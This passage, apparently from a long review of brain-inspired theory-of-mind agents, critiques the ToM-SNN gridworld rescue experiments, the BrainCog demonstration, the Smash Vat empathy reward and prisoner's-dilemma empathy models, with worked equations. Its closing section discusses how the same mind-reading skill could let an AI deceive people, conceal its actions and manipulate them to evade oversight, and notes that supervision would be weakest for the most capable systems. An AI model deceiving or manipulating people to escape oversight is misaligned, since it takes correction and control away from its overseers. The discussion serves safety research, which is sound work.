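The most useful missing experiment would disconnect the perspective taking module and give the rest of the network the bystander's own view. At the blind corner, the bystander should then help reckless and cautious pedestrians about as much as before, but stop rescuing experienced pedestrians from walkers those pedestrians can't see. If it still rescued them, something other than perspective taking would have to explain its success. Zeng and colleagues had already done this kind of experiment on Brain-ToM by cutting its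 inhibitory connections, so the group knew the method.

Such a test would need more episodes. If the estimate above is right, the bystander stopped an experienced pedestrian about six times in 100 episodes, and some of those stops may have been false alarms. With so few stops, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent. The paper's evidence that the network acts on another agent's false belief consists of these stops, the histograms and an illustrated example.

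Zhao and colleagues also did not compare ToM-SNN with a simple rule in which the bystander stops pedestrian 2 whenever the two pedestrians are close enough to collide on the next step. This rule needs no beliefs, policies or training, and it would prevent every collision between the pedestrians as long as the bystander can see both. ToM-SNN could at best match it on collisions. But the rule would also make unnecessary stops. At the blind corner, it would halt the cautious pedestrian, who was about to step aside anyway. ToM-SNN's advantage would have to come from stopping people less often, which the existing score could have measured directly because it deducts 10 points for helping.

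Zhao and colleagues leave out some results that would have been easy to collect. They do not report how often the policy label was right or how often the predicted move matched the real one, although the modules' outputs are readable. They also do not report what happened to pedestrian 1, the other party to the collision, whom a bystander might equally protect.

### A second demonstration, and the code

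Later in 2022, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues showed the same kind of rescue again in *BrainCog*, in what they call the "AI Safety Risks Experiment". A green agent first watched two others move in two different grids. The researchers then changed the layout slightly, blocking the view at a crossing so that the other two might collide. The green agent predicted the danger and stepped in when it had theory of mind, but did not help without it.

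This demonstration shows the order of events more clearly than the original paper does, because the agent learns about the others in one place and uses what it learned in another. It adds little evidence, since Zeng and colleagues show one test scene with theory of mind and one without, and do not report the number of runs, collisions or false alarms. The agent without theory of mind is also a weak comparison, because it has no other way to foresee a collision. The simple rule described above would presumably have passed the same test.

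Some code is public, including a theory-of-mind example in BrainCog's documentation with one script for training and another for testing. The laboratory also keeps a copy of BrainCog on OpenI, a Chinese site for open-source AI, with source code for about 20 models. The theory-of-mind example is a starting point for a replication, but its documentation does not mention the 2022 experiments or include instructions for reproducing their scores. The sample commands run 45 episodes, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained for 300, and even the testing command has its mode set to "train". The raw data, which should include the collision counts for pedestrian 2, are not online, but Zhao and colleagues say they will supply them on request.

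## Whether modelling others makes an agent protect them

An agent that foresees danger to others may do nothing about it, and one that rescues others may still walk into people itself. The gridworld experiments test foresight and rescue, but not whether the bystander avoids doing harm, because Zhao and colleagues made it reckless in every episode. The state evaluation module assesses the safety of the agent being watched, never the bystander's, so the bystander could stop one pedestrian at a blind corner and then collide with the other.

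The scores suggest that the bystander rarely or never collided. With cautious pedestrians, a single collision by the bystander in 100 episodes would have raised the spread of its score to about 3.8, but the reported spread is 0.82. However, the bystander seems to have reached its goal in four steps nearly every time, so its route may have kept it out of the way. This gap in the evidence matters because Zhao and colleagues define AI safety as the effort to deploy AI in ways that don't harm humanity. That definition is mainly about what an AI system itself does, and only secondarily about preventing other agents' accidents.

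### Knowledge and motive

The bystander helps because its designers wrote a rule that makes it help, and ToM-SNN only makes the prediction that triggers the rule. If they reversed the rule, so that the bystander blocked pedestrian 2 when the way was safe and let it go when a collision was coming, the network would need no retraining and its predictions would be just as accurate. If the bystander had instead learned from its own performance score whether to help, it would have learned not to, since helping lowers that score by 10 points and brings no reward.

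The group's next multi-agent model, from 2023, used the same kind of prediction for both cooperation and competition. One module predicts other agents' moves from the agent's own experience, another predicts them from observation, and each agent adjusts its behaviour to the predictions. The agents earned higher rewards than those using conventional multi-agent reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in both kinds of task. In a competitive task, predicting the other agent better means beating it more often. *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (2023) returned to cooperation, with agents that represent a perspective shared by their whole group.

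A model from outside the group separates prediction from concern and varies each on its own. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves its partner with 0. An agent gives weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. If it expects the partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating costs it 1 + p points on average and brings the partner 4 − p. The advantage of cooperating over defecting in that round is therefore

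(1 − λ)(−(1 + p)) + λ(4 − p) = 5λ − p − 1  (17)

This is positive for every p when λ is above 0.4, but negative for every p when λ is zero, so even a perfect prediction cannot then make cooperation the better choice within the round. In the simulations, pairs of agents that learned to predict each other but had λ = 0 never cooperated mutually, just like pairs without the learning. Pairs with the same learning and λ = 0.6 cooperated mutually in 95 per cent of rounds. The payoffs nearly guarantee this result, so it is more a clear demonstration of the distinction than a discovery.

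Prediction still had some effect. With λ = 0.4 and a cooperative partner, learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation from 46.9 to 52.8 per cent. Planning further ahead had a much larger effect when the partner copied the agent's last move, because such a partner repays cooperation. At λ = 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47.0 to 94.7 per cent. Pedestrian 2 cannot repay the bystander, so foresight alone would give the bystander no reason to help.

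The same arithmetic shows how much concern a rescue would require. If a pedestrian on a four-step walk is certain to collide unless stopped, and being stopped delays it by one step, then a rescue raises its final score from 0 to 35 points and lowers the bystander's by 10. A bystander that weighted the pedestrian's score by λ and its own by 1 − λ would help if 35λ exceeded 10(1 − λ), which means a λ above 0.22. This is a modest weight, but ToM-SNN gives no weight to the other agent's score.

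The group's announcement, *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others*, uses "cognitive empathy" as another name for theory of mind. The term is accurate if one distinguishes it from empathic concern, the desire to promote another's well-being. Albarracin and colleagues make this distinction and cite evidence that the two depend on different processes in the human brain.

### Stopping someone as a form of help

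Stopping somebody is a blunt way to help, and it costs something when the prediction is wrong. Let q be the probability that pedestrian 2 would really have collided. If the bystander stops it, it scores 35. If the bystander does nothing, it scores 0 with probability q and 38 otherwise. The expected gain from being stopped is

35 − 38(1 − q) = 38q − 3  (18)

Pedestrian 2 therefore benefits on average once the risk is above about 8 per cent. If the bystander's loss of 10 points counts equally, the risk has to be above about 34 per cent for a net benefit, or about 17 per cent if pedestrian 1's escape counts too. ToM-SNN can't apply these thresholds because it outputs only the winning verdict, not a probability.

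These thresholds are low because the penalty for a false alarm is only 3 points. Outside the grid, halting a car on a fast road could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Something similar could happen on the grid, since the network evaluates the move that the bystander prevents and not where pedestrian 2 is left standing. At the blind corner, pedestrian 1 might turn west once it is past the wall and walk into pedestrian 2, which the bystander has just stopped, and stopping pedestrian 2 again would not prevent the collision.

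A warning would sometimes be the better intervention. Telling an experienced pedestrian about pedestrian 1 would correct its false belief and let it decide what to do. A reckless pedestrian would ignore the warning, so the bystander would have to stop it. The policy inference module already distinguishes the two types, but the bystander uses that label only to decide whether to step in, not how.

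Whether stopping a reckless pedestrian helps it also depends on whose standard is used. Under the reward that trained the pedestrian, the bystander has only delayed it. The pedestrian counts as rescued only under the performance score, which Zhao and colleagues chose. This hardly matters for simulated pedestrians, but with people it would matter a good deal whether the helper was correcting a mistake or overriding a risk that someone had knowingly accepted.

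Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single kind of risk, with only one danger at a time. They leave moral trade-offs for later, and mention work on agents that are uncertain which ethical theory is right and have to balance several. Such a trade-off would arise if two pedestrians were in danger and the bystander could stop only one. The bystander would classify both as "unsafe", and the rule includes no other criterion for choosing between them.

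### Putting the motive into the reward

Lu, Feifei Zhao and Zeng, three of the five researchers who wrote the ToM-SNN paper, later worked on an agent that learns to rescue without such a rule. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its scenario from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Its "Smash Vat" environment is a seven-by-five grid where an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for every step. The agent can smash adjacent vats, some of which may hold a trapped person. The task reward gives no points for saving the person and no penalty for breaking a vat.

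The agent gets its reason to help from imagined tasks. Tong and colleagues generate N random reward functions, and the agent learns from its own movements how much each would pay in the long run. Q_i(s, a) is the value, under the i-th random reward, of taking action a in situation s. The empathy term compares an action with doing nothing (∅), starting from the other person's situation:

R_emp(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, ∅)]  (19)

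Suppose one random reward function gives 0.2 for each step that ends in the vat's cell and 0.9 for each step that ends in the cell beside it, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A person who stays trapped receives a total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. If the agent smashes the vat, the person receives 0.2 during that step and can then move next door, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3. Smashing the vat therefore adds 6.3. If the two rewards were swapped, the person would do best to stay in the vat's cell, and smashing the vat would add nothing. Averaged over many random reward functions, freeing someone has a positive value because it gives them more places to go.

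The agent can learn what being trapped is like because it gets stuck too if it walks into a vat. Brain-ToM relied on the same idea when its robots learned about blindfolds by wearing them. The full reward adds a penalty R_nse for actions that reduce the values available to the agent itself, which discourages needless smashing:

R_total = (R_env − αR_nse + βR_emp) / ((α + β)/2)  (20)

Here R_env is the task reward, and α and β weight the other two terms. Tong and colleagues then trained agents with parts of this reward missing. The table gives the share of the last 100 training episodes in which the agent rescued the person.

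| Setting | Task reward only | Task and penalty | Task and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicHumanVatGoalEnv | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| SideHumanVatGoalEnv | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| CShapeHumanVatGoalEnv | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| SmashAndDetourEnv | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The first row shows the risk of judging motives by behaviour. The vat is on the shortest route, so an agent with no concern for anybody frees the person 98.7 per cent of the time just by taking that route. In SideHumanVatGoalEnv, the person is off the route and a rescue requires a detour. The rescue rate rises from 0.0 per cent without the empathy term to 99.8 per cent with it, which is good evidence that the term causes the rescues.

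Tong and colleagues describe the motivation as intrinsic and the alignment as autonomous. The agent does learn the values in equation 19, and it works out for itself when to make a detour and which vat to break, which goes well beyond following a rule that names the action in advance. But the designers still supplied the motive, through the reward. They chose to include the other person's values and to give them a positive weight, β. A negative β would reward the agent for leaving the person in the vat.

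In principle, the empathy term also covers the harm that ToM-SNN leaves out, because it turns negative when an action leaves someone worse off than doing nothing would. None of the settings test this, because the only person in them is already trapped. The term also measures a person's options, not their wishes, so the agent would also rescue someone who had climbed into a vat to hide.

The Smash Vat study does not involve false belief. The agent sees the whole grid and the trapped person never moves, so the agent has no hidden information to reason about and no policy to infer. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) treats a difference in information between agents as a precondition for theory of mind to be useful. By that standard, the experiment involves almost no mind-reading. It tests concern for others, which ToM-SNN lacks even though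 it attempts mind-reading.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, propose deriving concern from policy inference. Their system observes a 15-by-15 grid in which one agent heads for an edge and a decoy moves at random. Nobody labels the actions or marks which of the two is the agent. The system starts from the weights of an agent trained on a different game, collecting food, and searches for movements that a variation of that agent could have produced. After 35 episodes, it imitated the edge-seeking agent far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the original. This is a real advance in inference over ToM-SNN, which needed the true policy labels during training, but Kuhn and colleagues tested it only with full visibility and a single real agent to find.

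Zhao and colleagues call the present task "purely epistemic" and leave making the agent care about others to future work, in which the system would merge the inferred policy with its own. It is doubtful that this would protect others, because adopting someone's aims protects them only if those aims include their own safety. A bystander that merged its policy with a reckless pedestrian's would take on that pedestrian's disregard for collisions. The idea looks better for an experienced pedestrian, whose habit of avoiding others, combined with the bystander's clearer view, would lead to the right move.

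### When the same skill serves deception

Deceiving somebody requires knowing what they can see and what they will do if they believe something false, which ToM-SNN's perspective taking and action prediction modules are meant to work out. A bystander that can tell when a wall hides one walker from another can use the same ability to find a place to hide. ToM-SNN can't plant a false belief, but this is because of the actions available to the bystander rather than a limit of its modules.

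In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) expect that strong theory of mind would help an AI system understand human intentions, but warn that the system might also use it "to evade effective oversight through deception, concealment, and persuasive manipulation". They cite a 2024 study by Hagendorff in which large language models could already induce false beliefs in other agents. They argue that theory of mind must therefore be combined with principled constraints, real-time human oversight and what they call self-other resonance, meaning that the system cares about others' interests as if they were its own and understands how its actions affect them.

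They rely on outside supervision to set limits that the system may not cross and to decide priorities in moral dilemmas, where the system's own standard of justice may not match what people want. Resonance is meant to give the system a reason to respect those limits. They thus concede that understanding others is not enough to make an agent protect them, since the constraints and oversight would otherwise be unnecessary.

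Resonance would supply the motive to protect others, but the evidence for it is still thin. Zeng and colleagues cite two early studies, one of which, Smash Vat, gives the agent nobody to deceive. They also doubt that people could effectively supervise a system much more intelligent than themselves, so oversight would be weakest for the systems most capable of deception. They propose building in empathy early, while people can still control AI, and adding automated checks that people can interpret. It is not yet known whether empathy instilled then would survive large gains in ability.

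Others can exploit an agent's concern for them if they can count on it. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ = 0.6 with one that always defected, the first agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning 0 points a round while its partner earned 5. They suggest letting λ depend on how the partner behaves, but have not yet built this. The pedestrians in ToM-SNN's tests had fixed policies, so they could not learn to take advantage of the bystander. Pedestrians that kept learning might learn that they no longer needed to look out for others, because the bystander would stop them in time and lose the 10 points.
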